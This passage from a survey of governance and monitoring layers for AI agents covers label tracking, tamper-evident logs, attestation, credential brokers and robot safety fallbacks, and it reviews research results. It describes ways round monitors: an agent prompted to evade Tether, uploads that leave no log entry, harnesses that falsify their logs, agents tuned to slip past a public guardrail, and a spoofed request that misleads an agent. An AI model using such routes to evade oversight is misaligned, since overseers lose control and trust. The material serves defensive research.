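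| Write to a file | The file takes the higher of its own label and the context's. |
| Create a file | The new file's content takes the context's label. |
| Copy, concatenate, download to a file | The destination takes the highest label among its sources and its folder. |
| Delete a file | The file's labels return to the lowest level. |
| Send from the context, upload a file | The labels don't change, but the policy checks them first. |
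| Raise the agent's privileges | Tether records the new privilege level. |

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose inventory is labeled Sensitive. The agent may read the inventory and upload a status report to an outside site, but the inventory must not leave the company. In simplified form, the policy allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

| Step | Abstract action | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
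|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent uploads the report. | upload(report, site) | Public | Allow |
| 2. It copies the inventory over the report. | copy(inventory, report) | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3. It uploads the report again. | upload(report, site) | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so checking each command separately must give both the same verdict. Tether can distinguish them because the copy changed the report's label. If the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files first, the label moves with each copy and the same rule applies. The agent can still upload a different file it copied from a public template.

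A monitor could instead search a log of past events for a connection between the inventory and the upload. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a system from Amazon that checks rules over such a log. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each way the data could have travelled. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, a chain of *j* copies can take *mʲ* forms, so a policy that covers chains of up to *k* copies needs

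> m + m² + ... + mᵏ

patterns. With four kinds of copying and up to three copies, that is 84 patterns, and a chain of four copies would escape them all.

Labels are less precise once data enter the model. If the office agent reads a customer list labelled Sensitive, its context becomes and stays Sensitive. The test policy then blocks even the note about the moved meeting, as Schneider's automaton did. The usual remedy is declassification, an action that lowers a label when someone with authority decides that the data are safe to release. Tether's prototype lacks this action, which Sistla and colleagues consider easy to add, but somebody would then have to judge whether the note contains anything from the list.

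The translation is similarly cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the script used nothing from the first file. System calls don't show what a program did with the data in its memory, so Tether assumes a copy to avoid missing one.

Tether's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the test policy for sequences of abstract actions of any length. One is that Secret data never enter the agent's context if the context started without any. In the notation of the adapter argument, these proofs cover *g* and take the output of *h* as given. To test *h*, the researchers generated chains of file operations with known translations, ran each one through randomly chosen system mechanisms and compared the results. They also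 told an agent to get around the monitor, and its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed.

### What the 100 per cent covers

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for software agents, each with harmless runs and runs in which the agent also pursued a harmful goal. It compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands. For this comparison, the reviewing model also received Tether's policy in writing.

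| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether caught every harmful run on both benchmarks. On LinuxArena, the language model missed only two harmful runs and blocked fewer harmless ones than Tether did, so the advantage of a formal translation depends on the task.

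These runs are only the ones that Tether can translate. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that they couldn't replay, and runs with actions that Tether doesn't trace or model. They divide the runs outside Tether's scope into two groups:

- **Harm that lies in the content.** An agent may put bad code into a file that it is allowed to edit, and no label or destination reveals this. Such runs make up 28.2 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena.
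- **Background programs and databases.** Tether can detect that an agent is using one but can't follow the data inside it. A stricter policy that forbids both would intercept another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent.

The paper gives these percentages without counts and doesn't make clear which total they refer to. They are still large enough to show that the 100 per cent figure isn't representative of agents' work in general. The paper also doesn't report how much legitimate work the stricter policy would block, which matters because many ordinary programming tasks need a database.

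The false-positive rates may also be optimistic, because the researchers tested each draft of the policy on benchmark runs and revised it with a language model's help until it stopped blocking too many harmless runs. The policy would not be tuned to a company's tasks if they differed from the benchmark's. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files and 7 involved undeclared internet addresses. A company might want to block some of these anyway. The other 17 involved commands, such as a search through every folder, that opened secret files whether or not the agent used their contents.

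Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each real one when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and Tether stops it. At its overall false-positive rate of 4.7 per cent, Tether would also stop about 47 harmless runs, so roughly 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

### A general vocabulary or a Unix one?

The labels don't depend on the operating system. A copy is as sensitive as its source on any system, and the proofs about combining policies hold for any set of labels that a company can order in the same way. The eleven actions are more specific to Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. They assume that data sit in files with paths and folders, that programs communicate over network connections, and that an agent is either an ordinary user or an administrator. The test policy refers to Unix locations, and the translation is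 a long table of Linux system calls. AgentBouncer's arbiter could probably interpret a Windows path without changes, but someone would have to rewrite many of the preset rules that make it practical to run.

The vocabulary of low-level events is too coarse for databases. A database typically runs as a background program that opened its files long before the agent's query, and the agent only sends it bytes and receives bytes back. Tether's test policy gives the whole database one label, so a request for the office's opening hours and a request for the customer list both become "receive from the database" with the same sensitivity. A low label allows the agent to send the customer list outside the system, while a high label prevents it from telling a client when the office opens.

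Sistla and colleagues suggest that future work add actions specific to databases. They don't discuss browsers, where the changes would be at least as large. The table lists what databases and browsers would each probably need.

| Part of Tether | For a database | For a web browser |
|---|---|---|
| What carries a label | Tables, columns, rows and query results | Sites, tabs, form fields and signed-in accounts |
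| Actions | Query, update, combine tables, export, grant access | Open a page, fill in a field, submit, download, change a permission |
| Source of events | The database server, or a proxy that parses queries | The browser's interface for extensions or automation |
| Holding an effect | A transaction that the database can cancel | Holding the request, because the browser can't recall it once the site has it |
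| Privileges | Roles and permissions on individual tables | The powers of each signed-in account |

Some actions would carry over with little change. Combining two tables resembles concatenating two files, and the result can take the higher of their two labels. Other actions have no good counterpart. A count of the company's customers comes from the customer list but may be harmless to publish, so the policy would need a way to declassify totals.

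Even with a complete record of browser actions, a monitor could not always determine what they meant. Database queries use a language with defined operations, whereas the effect of a click depends on the site. "Confirm" may save a draft on one site and place an order on another, so a browser adapter would need information about what the buttons do on each site the agent uses.

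## Why should the monitor believe evidence from an environment it does not run?

A monitor that interprets every recorded event correctly can still be wrong if the records include events that never happened or omit the one that mattered. Suppose the company hires a supplier to run its office agent. The governance layer runs on the company's own computers and receives records from the supplier's. According to those records, the agent read the customer list and then sent only a note about a meeting. The supplier's software wrote all of the records, so the layer's verdict is reliable only if that software accurately reported what the agent did.

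### Who has to be honest

A monitor can draw on six kinds of evidence. The table begins with what the agent itself produces and moves outwards.

| Evidence | Who must be honest, or what must be intact | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The model, and anyone whose text influenced it | What the agent claims to have done, and its stated reason | Whether the agent did it |
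| The harness's snapshot or log | The harness and the people who run it | The conversation, tool calls and results | Anything the harness left out or invented |
| The kernel's trace | The kernel, the program that collects the trace, and anyone with administrator rights | Which programs ran, which files they opened and where they connected | What the data meant, or what other machines did |
| The host's record | The host's owner and the monitor on the host | What crossed the boundary of the agent's virtual machine | The agent's reasons, or effects that took another route |
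| Hardware attestation | The hardware maker or cloud provider, and whoever published the expected software | Which software the machine loaded | Whether that software behaves well, or what other machines do |
| The log of the service acted upon | The service's provider | That an effect arrived, and from which account | Who used the account, or what happened at other services |

Evidence lower in the table isn't always more useful. The agent can't easily falsify a mail server's log, but the log doesn't include the employee's request, which would explain why twelve customers' names went to a restaurant.

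Evidence from the kernel can be trusted only if nobody has taken over the kernel. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Attestation is All You Need* for AEGIS, a system for shared scientific computing clusters. A program on each machine records the agent's system calls, signs the record and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the record with the files, tools and destinations the agent's task allows, and issues random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports.

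AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack its developers implemented and raised no false alarms on their harmless workflows. With reports every second, the median detection delay was under a second. But the agent can send an email in that time, so suspending its job may prevent only later emails. The tests also assume an attacker who starts without administrator rights and never gets the verifier's signing keys.

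### A log of three entries

A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a hash, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

> *hᵢ* = H(*entryᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here is a log of the office agent's morning, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

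| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, read the customer list | none | 7c1e |
| 09:05, sent a client a note about a meeting | 7c1e | b240 |
| 09:10, ended the session | b240 | 19fd |

Suppose someone changes the first entry to "read the lunch menu". Its hash becomes, say, 52aa, which doesn't match the 7c1e stored in the second entry. Correcting the second entry changes that entry's hash too, so the person has to recompute every hash to the end of the log. The last hash is then no longer 19fd, and the company can detect the change if it kept a copy of 19fd.

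Someone with full control of a hash-chained log can rewrite all of it and leave a chain that verifies, unless a copy of the latest hash is stored out of their reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which chains a log of authorisation decisions, acknowledges this limit and lets operators store such a copy elsewhere. Another protection is to mix a secret key into every hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this method detected all 500 tampering attempts in a test on ten-entry logs. The attackers in that test didn't have the key, but a harness that keeps its own log normally would.

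Now suppose that at 09:07 the agent uploads the customer list through the shell, and the harness logs only calls to its named tools. The log still has the same three entries. Every hash matches, and so does the company's copy of 19fd. The chain reveals only changes to recorded entries, so it can't reveal an upload that was never recorded.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that if the audited party alone writes the log, no method that reads only the log can establish that the agent complied. As with adapters, a run that followed the rule and a run with an unlogged violation can leave identical logs. Signatures don't help, because the unlogged action changes nothing that anyone signed.

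Zhao illustrates the result with invented records. An agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments sent outside the company, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record therefore proves that an email is missing from the log, but not who sent it.

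A claim of compliance is easier to refute than to support. If the company claims that a person approved every outside email the agent sent, one genuine outside email without an approval refutes the claim, provided the list of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have revealed any unapproved email. Some developers therefore promise less. For example, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects the events that reach its recorder but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event will.

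### Microsoft's audit specification

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the toolkit that includes ACS, requires a record of every action relevant to governance, on the reasoning that an agent can't get authorisation without leaving a record. But an agent that uploads a file through an unchecked shell never requests authorisation, so this reasoning doesn't cover the upload.

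The toolkit can also lose events it has observed. Governance events wait in a queue before export to other systems. When the queue is full, at 1,024 events by default, the toolkit discards the oldest. It must count the discarded events, so an operator can find out how many are missing but not what they were. Microsoft presents the limit as a defence against an attacker who floods the log. The limit stops the queue from exhausting the computer's memory, but an attacker who creates trivial events faster than the toolkit can export them could push out an important one. If the toolkit fails to save an entry, the agent keeps running, because the storage code must not raise an error in the program that called it.

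The specification proposes detecting gaps partly from sequential entry identifiers, but elsewhere it defines those identifiers as random strings, which can't reveal a missing entry.

In version 1.0, each hash in the chain covers only nine fields, which don't include the approver's identity, the policy version or the hash of the action's arguments. Microsoft warns that someone could change these three without breaking the chain, and plans to cover them in version 1.1. The nine fields also leave out the policy decision and the rule that matched. Unless the developers copy such details into the entry's general data field, someone with access to the log could add a manager's name as the approver of an email, and the chain would still verify.

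The toolkit's public preview doesn't yet store its summary hashes with an outside party, so whoever controls the storage can rewrite the entries and recompute the hashes.

### A second author for the record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness falsifies its own log. They gave a coding harness a hash chain and made it falsify the log in 28 runs. In half of the runs, it left out the model's reply, and in the other half, it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified every time because the harness had hashed the false version.

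Harnesses also lose information even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, this and a similar fault left tool calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

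A monitor cannot reliably detect altered records just by reading them carefully, so it needs better evidence. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked language models and a panel of people to identify the altered copies. One model identified 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. The panel identified 37 per cent of the altered copies.

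A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. One logger copied all traffic between the harness and the model, and another recorded every process started and every file changed. A program compared this outside record with the harness's own, treating anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a rewrite. On 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered records.

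The two loggers detect different kinds of falsification. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model received the result. The log of model traffic therefore recorded the false pass, but the process log recorded the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 cases.

This method isn't fully independent of the environment. Each harness's log format needs its own small adapter, a rule of 15 to 26 lines. The harness must also be unable to alter the outside record or reach the model without going through the logger. And the company has to trust whoever runs the loggers, unless someone else has a copy. In the 84 runs, the model provider had one, and all 708 of its stored calls matched the outside record exactly. Each run was limited to seven minutes, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

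Few organisations could make this comparison today. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks, using a language model to read the source code and a second model to check its findings. They found no framework with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

### Receipts for decisions

A signed receipt is evidence of one decision by the governance layer. In AgentBound, which doesn't trust the agent's runtime, the process has four steps:

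1. The service receives a proposed action, described by its operation, resource, parameters, risk and context.
2. It checks the action against the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's signed rules, and a description of what the action does at the receiving site. The strictest of the three judgments decides the outcome.
3. The service prepares a receipt with the action, the exact versions of the rules, the judgments and the outcome. The agent signs it first, and the service then signs everything, including the agent's signature.
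4. An auditor can later verify both signatures, retrieve the same versions of the rules and repeat the evaluation.

In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the receipt records that a person must approve the launch. If someone later changes the verdict to "permit", the service's signature no longer matches. If the service itself signed a verdict that didn't follow from the rules, the auditor's replay would reveal it.

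However, the replay uses the inputs in the receipt, and some of those come from the untrusted runtime. Suppose the runtime describes the office agent's message as a routine note and omits that the agent has read the customer list. The service permits the message and issues a receipt. A year later, an auditor finds that the signatures are valid and that replaying the decision from the same inputs gives the same answer, even though the decision was wrong.

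The service also completes the receipt before the action runs, so a receipt can't prove that the message went out, or that the text sent matched the text described. An agent that sends a message without consulting the service leaves no receipt. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* puts such agents outside the system's boundary. The paper also assumes that the owner's and the service's signing keys are safe, and that a tamper-evident ledger stores every receipt.

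The paper reports no measurements. It defines a benchmark that would measure delay and count correct verdicts, violations that get through and receipts that verify, but it leaves the results to a later release.

Approvals also need to be recorded by a system independent of the agent's environment. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logs that an employee confirmed an email, but the company's authorisation server has no matching approval. A receipt based on that confirmation would show little more than that the interface recorded a click.

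### Remote attestation, step by step

A receipt is convincing only if the service that signed it was running the right software. Remote attestation lets one machine give another signed evidence of the software it has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in attestation. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a formal standard, but it provides common terms for hardware from different makers.

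The attester is the machine that has to prove something about itself. The verifier judges its evidence. The relying party uses that judgment to make a decision. In the office example, the attester could be the supplier's machine, the verifier a service run by the company's security team, and the relying party the database that holds the customer list. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. **Preparation.** The hardware maker puts a signing key in the machine and vouches for it. The software's publisher supplies reference values, which are the hashes that the correct software should produce.
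2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, permanent code in the hardware hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for the governance layer.
3. **Evidence.** The machine signs the collected hashes and sends them to the verifier, with information that shows when it made them.
4. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the signature against the maker's endorsement and compares the hashes with the reference values. It then issues an attestation result.
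5. **Decision.** The database applies its own policy to the result and releases the customer list or refuses.

The verifier interprets the evidence so that the database doesn't have to. It can accept evidence in several formats and return results in one, so a company can use the same policy for machines from different makers. Machines can also check one another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, a system called CrossGuard lets protected environments on Intel and AMD hardware attest to each other without a shared trust infrastructure.

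A successful attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, but doesn't show that the software is any good. If the supplier's harness checks its message tool but not its shell, attestation will still confirm that the machine loaded that harness. The procedure above also measures each program before it starts, so the measurement doesn't cover what an attacker does to the program while it runs.

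Attestation also does not reveal what other machines are doing. The supplier could run an approved agent on one machine and an unapproved agent on another, both using the same password for the company's mail account. The first machine would pass every check while the second sent the customer list to an outsider. To prevent this, the company would have to give the password only to the attested machine, or have the mail service reject all other machines.

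The hardware has weaknesses of its own, and Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a problem similar to the company's. A developer offers an agent as an online service and claims that it always runs with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. Users can't inspect the developer's machine, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

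Their solution puts a public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail, in a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. For each answer, the hardware signs a document with two items:

> *m* = the hash of the wrapper program
> *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

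where *x* is the user's request and *r* is the answer. A user compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, recomputes *d*, and checks the signature. If all three checks succeed, the answer came through that wrapper, although the agent inside remains secret.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Verification detected every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed document and 100 to the answer. The guardrail and the agent's replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary machine. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and a user could verify the result in 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a typical ordinary machine that can run the agent, mainly because everything has to fit in protected memory.

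These results show that the proof is practical and hard to forge. How much safety it implies depends on the guardrail. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, so a valid proof could accompany much of the unsafe content it missed. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and design an agent whose answers get past it. An agent that can run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts. They warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety.

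The strength of the evidence also depends on what the measured program includes. In the experiments, the Llama Guard model ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered only the code that called the model, and users had to decide for themselves whether to trust the service. In the demonstration on Telegram, the signed hash covered the answer but not the request, so it couldn't prove which question the agent had answered.

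### Where the trust goes

Cryptography has a different effect on each of the assumptions that the company makes about its supplier.

| Assumption | What cryptography does to it |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the record after it was written | Removes it for people without the signing key, or for everyone if an outsider holds the latest hash |
| The governance layer's verdict followed from its rules | Removes it, if an auditor can repeat the decision from the same inputs |
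| The supplier runs the software that it claims to run | Moves it to the hardware maker or cloud provider, and to the publisher of the reference values |
| A signature comes from the agent or service it names | Moves it to whoever holds the key |
| The record includes every action | Leaves it alone |
| The recorded inputs are true | Leaves it alone |
| The rules and the software are good enough | Leaves it alone |

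Moving trust from the supplier to a chip maker can be worthwhile, because a maker with thousands of customers has less reason to hide one leaked list than the supplier that leaked it. But many companies then depend on the same maker, and a stolen key can make false evidence look genuine. If the supplier holds the keys for the log, the receipts and the reference values, the company still has to trust the supplier, so choosing who holds the keys is part of choosing who runs the layer.

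The company needs other evidence for the assumptions that cryptography doesn't cover. Testing can show whether the rules and the software work. To find an upload that the supplier never recorded, the company needs a record from a place that the upload had to pass through, whichever machine sent it. If the list is stored in a hosted database, the database provider's log may be the only such record.

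## Can the check sit with the services and machines the agent acts on?

A database provider that can log requests for the customer list can also refuse them. So the company could guard the things an agent acts on, such as the database, the mail service or a robot's motors, instead of watching the supplier's computers.

### An agent without credentials

Most agents hold standing credentials, such as a password or access key that works at any time, so they can make a change even after a governance layer denies it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses a form of credential brokering to prevent this. The agent can read information and propose changes, but only a separate program, the broker, can obtain credentials to carry them out. The cloud services reject changes from any other source except emergency accounts that people control.

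In the paper's example, an agent has to open a firewall port for a new service:

1. **Proposal.** The agent submits a contract that names the operation, the firewall, the port and the range of addresses that may use it.
2. **Admission.** Another service checks the contract against the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate. The certificate includes the contract, the state of the system at that moment, the policy version, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
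3. **Verification.** The agent's software sends the certificate and the request to the broker, which checks that the two match. The broker also rejects a certificate that has expired, that someone has already used, or that predates a change of policy. It then queries the live system. If an administrator has removed that part of the network since admission, the broker refuses.
4. **Credential.** The broker obtains a temporary credential for this one operation on this one firewall.
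5. **Execution.** The broker makes the change and signs a record of the result.

Each platform needs its own way to reject requests from anyone but the broker. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, account-wide rules deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker. AWS can limit a credential to a firewall operation but can't always limit it to one port, so the broker's proxy checks the port number first. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the agent's account has no permission to create, alter or delete protected resources. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce some part of a contract, the broker refuses the request. For whole rules, Basin and colleagues asked whether the layer controls the event that matters, and the broker in effect checks this for every request.

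### What the tests covered

The broker rejected all 1,000 cases that the developers ran in each of nine scenarios, including reused certificates, altered requests and a lost connection to the service that revokes certificates. It added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 to an AWS firewall change, although the paper's conclusion gives 195 for AWS. Nearly all the AWS delay came from querying the live system and obtaining the credential. That delay is acceptable for a firewall change but, according to the paper, not for control loops that work in microseconds.

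Revocation took up to 5.2 seconds because the broker refreshes its information every five seconds. The check for changes in the live system can also be too strict. When it allowed no differences, the broker rejected 4.2 per cent of requests in a simulated workload whose background changes included edits to a firewall's description or tags.

The developers measured delays on live cloud services but simulated the lost connections and crashes, and no language model took part. In all nine scenarios, the rejections came from the broker or its own components. No scenario had an agent call the cloud directly with a forgotten access key, the bypass the design exists to prevent. The paper's proof covers that case only by assuming that no agent has such a key and that the cloud would refuse it.

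### Protected and unprotected resources

If those assumptions hold, the check on protected resources doesn't depend on the agent's environment. Suppose the company puts its hosted database behind a broker. Exporting the customer list to an outside account is a change, so it needs a certificate. Without one, the export fails whether the request comes from a shell, a harness that ignores denials or a second, unapproved agent, because none of them has a credential that the database accepts. The company doesn't need an adapter for the supplier's harness, and it can confirm that the database refused the export without relying on the supplier's logs.

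But reading the list isn't a change, and the design leaves agents with read-only access to collect evidence for their proposals. If that access includes the customer list, the agent can read it and paste the names into a form on a stranger's website. The company can't configure that website to demand a certificate. The company could also broker reads, but then the layer would have to decide whether to release the list before the agent has done anything with it. To enforce this rule, the company still needs some control over the routes out of the agent's environment, such as an isolated machine with a monitored connection.

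Coverage also depends on the company finding every resource and every path to it. An access key left in an old script gives agents a way around the broker. *Sovereign Execution Broker* acknowledges that removing standing privileges from existing systems is complex, and that a broker outage blocks every agent's changes.

### Valid authority, wrong purpose

A service that checks the requests it receives can establish that a request carries valid authority, but the request may still serve the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

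Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

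The checks had all worked correctly. The compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, but had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy's colleagues added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it. A longer list of permissions isn't equivalent. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different.

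The office agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the company lets it share records with outside advisers, and a stranger posing as the accountant emails a request for the customer list. The agent proposes sharing the list with the stranger's address. If the admission service has only a rule that permits sharing with advisers, it signs a certificate. The certificate matches the request, nobody has used it before, and the database hasn't changed, so the broker shares the list. The company's authority has been used for the stranger's purpose. *Sovereign Execution Broker* acknowledges that the broker will carry out a harmful proposal if the admission service certifies it.

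The database normally can't distinguish this request from one for the real accountant, because the difference is where the address came from, which *Kairos* tries to track.

A certificate for one action resembles a capability, because it both identifies the action and authorises it. In Hardy's design, the user who chose the file also supplied the authority, but here the agent writes the proposal. The company could come closer to Hardy's design by having an employee choose a recipient from the address book, which would give the agent permission to write only to that person. The false accountant's email couldn't create such a permission. However, the permission wouldn't limit what the agent writes, so the agent could still send the customer list to a genuine client.

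### A governance layer for a robot

A robot's motors can also be set to accept commands from only one source. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts a governance layer between an agent and a robot on this principle. The agent requests a packaged skill, such as grasping an object, instead of commanding the motors. Each skill's description lists the conditions it needs, its risk, the environments that allow it and a way to undo it. The layer can allow the request, deny it, modify it (for example, by lowering the speed) or escalate it to a person.

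The layer has to keep checking a physical action after approving it, because conditions can change while the robot moves. In the paper's example, a robot with an arm must fetch an object from a shared workspace. The layer allows a gentler grasp than the agent requested and monitors the sensors. When someone walks into the area, the layer pauses the arm and hands the decision to a person, then lets the arm resume once the area is clear.

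Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. They compared it with five alternatives, including their own versions of AutoRT and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that filter a robot's plans before it acts. Each figure is a percentage.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during movement | Successful recoveries from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
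| No governance | 0 | 0 | 33.4 |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5 | 35.1 | 58.0 |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2 | 0 | 32.0 |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2 | 0 | 38.3 |
| Full governance layer | 96.2 | 61.3 | 90.7 |

The full layer was no better than the two filters at blocking unauthorised actions in advance. But after the robot had started moving, it carried on unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases with the full layer, compared with 100 per cent with the filters.

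The 61.3 per cent is mostly an input to the simulation, though. The researchers gave the monitor a set probability of noticing each violation, which averaged 60 per cent across four environments. When they varied that probability from zero to one, detection rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent. They argue that a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, but the results of this test don't include false alarms, so the highest setting appears to have no drawback. The experiment shows what the layer could do with a detector of a given quality, but not how well a real detector would recognise a person or a slipping object.

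The layer detected people near the robot in only 24.8 per cent of cases. Each environment has a profile that sets limits and approval rules. Only the profile for spaces shared with people turns on monitoring for people nearby. Under the other three, the layer ignores the signal by design. So if an operator leaves a robot on its testing profile and a visitor walks in, the rules can work as written and still fail to protect the visitor.

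To adapt the layer to a new environment, an operator can replace the limits in its profile without changing the agent. Qin and colleagues left tests of that adaptation, and tests on real robots, for later work, and they don't claim that the layer would work on every machine unchanged. The layer also needs separate skills to check, but some robots use a single learned model that turns camera images directly into movement. A layer for those robots would have to limit something else, such as the arm's speed or reach.

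### A second controller in place of a refusal

Qin and colleagues' design halts all actions when the governance layer fails, but they warn that halting can itself cause failures in time-critical work. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents an older answer from control engineering, the Simplex architecture, which lets a factory replace control software while its machinery runs. The paper describes a plant whose managers refused a proven improvement because the previous change to the code had shut down production.

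The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A monitor lets the complex controller run until its commands would bring the machine too close to danger, then switches to the simple one. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also switches back once the machine is safe and stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same arrangement to systems with deep-learning components, which perform well but are not guaranteed to be safe.

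Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the monitor doesn't have to judge whether a command is correct. It only has to predict whether the resulting state would stay within the stability margin. In symbols, let *x* be the machine's current state and *u* the complex controller's command. Let *f(x, u)* be the state that the command would produce, and let *S* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. Then:

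> If *f(x, u)* is in *S*, carry out *u*. Otherwise, carry out the simple controller's command.

This differs from a governance layer's "deny" because the machine always receives some command. The engineers also have to know a lot about the particular machine, because the prediction *f*, the safe set *S* and the simple controller are all specific to it.

### When is it safe to stop?

Stopping is a safe fallback for a parked cart on level ground. For a moving cart, the layer has to know how far it will travel before it stops. If the cart moves at speed *v* and the brakes slow it at a constant rate *a*, then, ignoring any delay before the brakes act, the stopping distance is

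> *d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

A cart moving at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop on a dry floor, where it can slow by 2 metres per second every second, and 4 metres on a wet floor, where it can slow by only 0.5. If a person stands 3 metres ahead, the cart can still brake in time on the dry floor but not on the wet one. The rule "don't hit anyone" is the same in both cases, but the governance layer needs the cart's speed and an estimate of the floor's grip to apply it.

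An aircraft in flight can't stop. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose fallback is a second flight controller based on control laws from the older 747. Those laws had been in use for more than 25 years, and engineers understood them well. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle. If the aircraft left that range before the switch, the second controller might not be able to save it.

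Even the same machine can need different fallbacks in different situations. In one example from Qin and colleagues, a robot arm undoes a grasp by releasing the object and pulling back. That works if the object is resting on a table, but a glass held in mid-air would fall. Wear and damage also change how a machine responds, so a fallback that engineers verified for an intact machine may not work on a damaged one.

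Sha and colleagues assume that the monitor can observe the machine's state and that the controllers can change it. With a robot, observation is often harder. A correct braking rule doesn't help if the camera misses the person. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pairing of a learned component and a safety component to perception instead of control.

A safe machine can still break the company's rules. A delivery robot could carry a printed customer list out of the building without risking a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a related point about cars, where most safety filters deal with collisions and staying on the road. It adds checks on whether a command keeps the car out of restricted areas and leaves it able to finish its trip.

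### What carries over from software to machines

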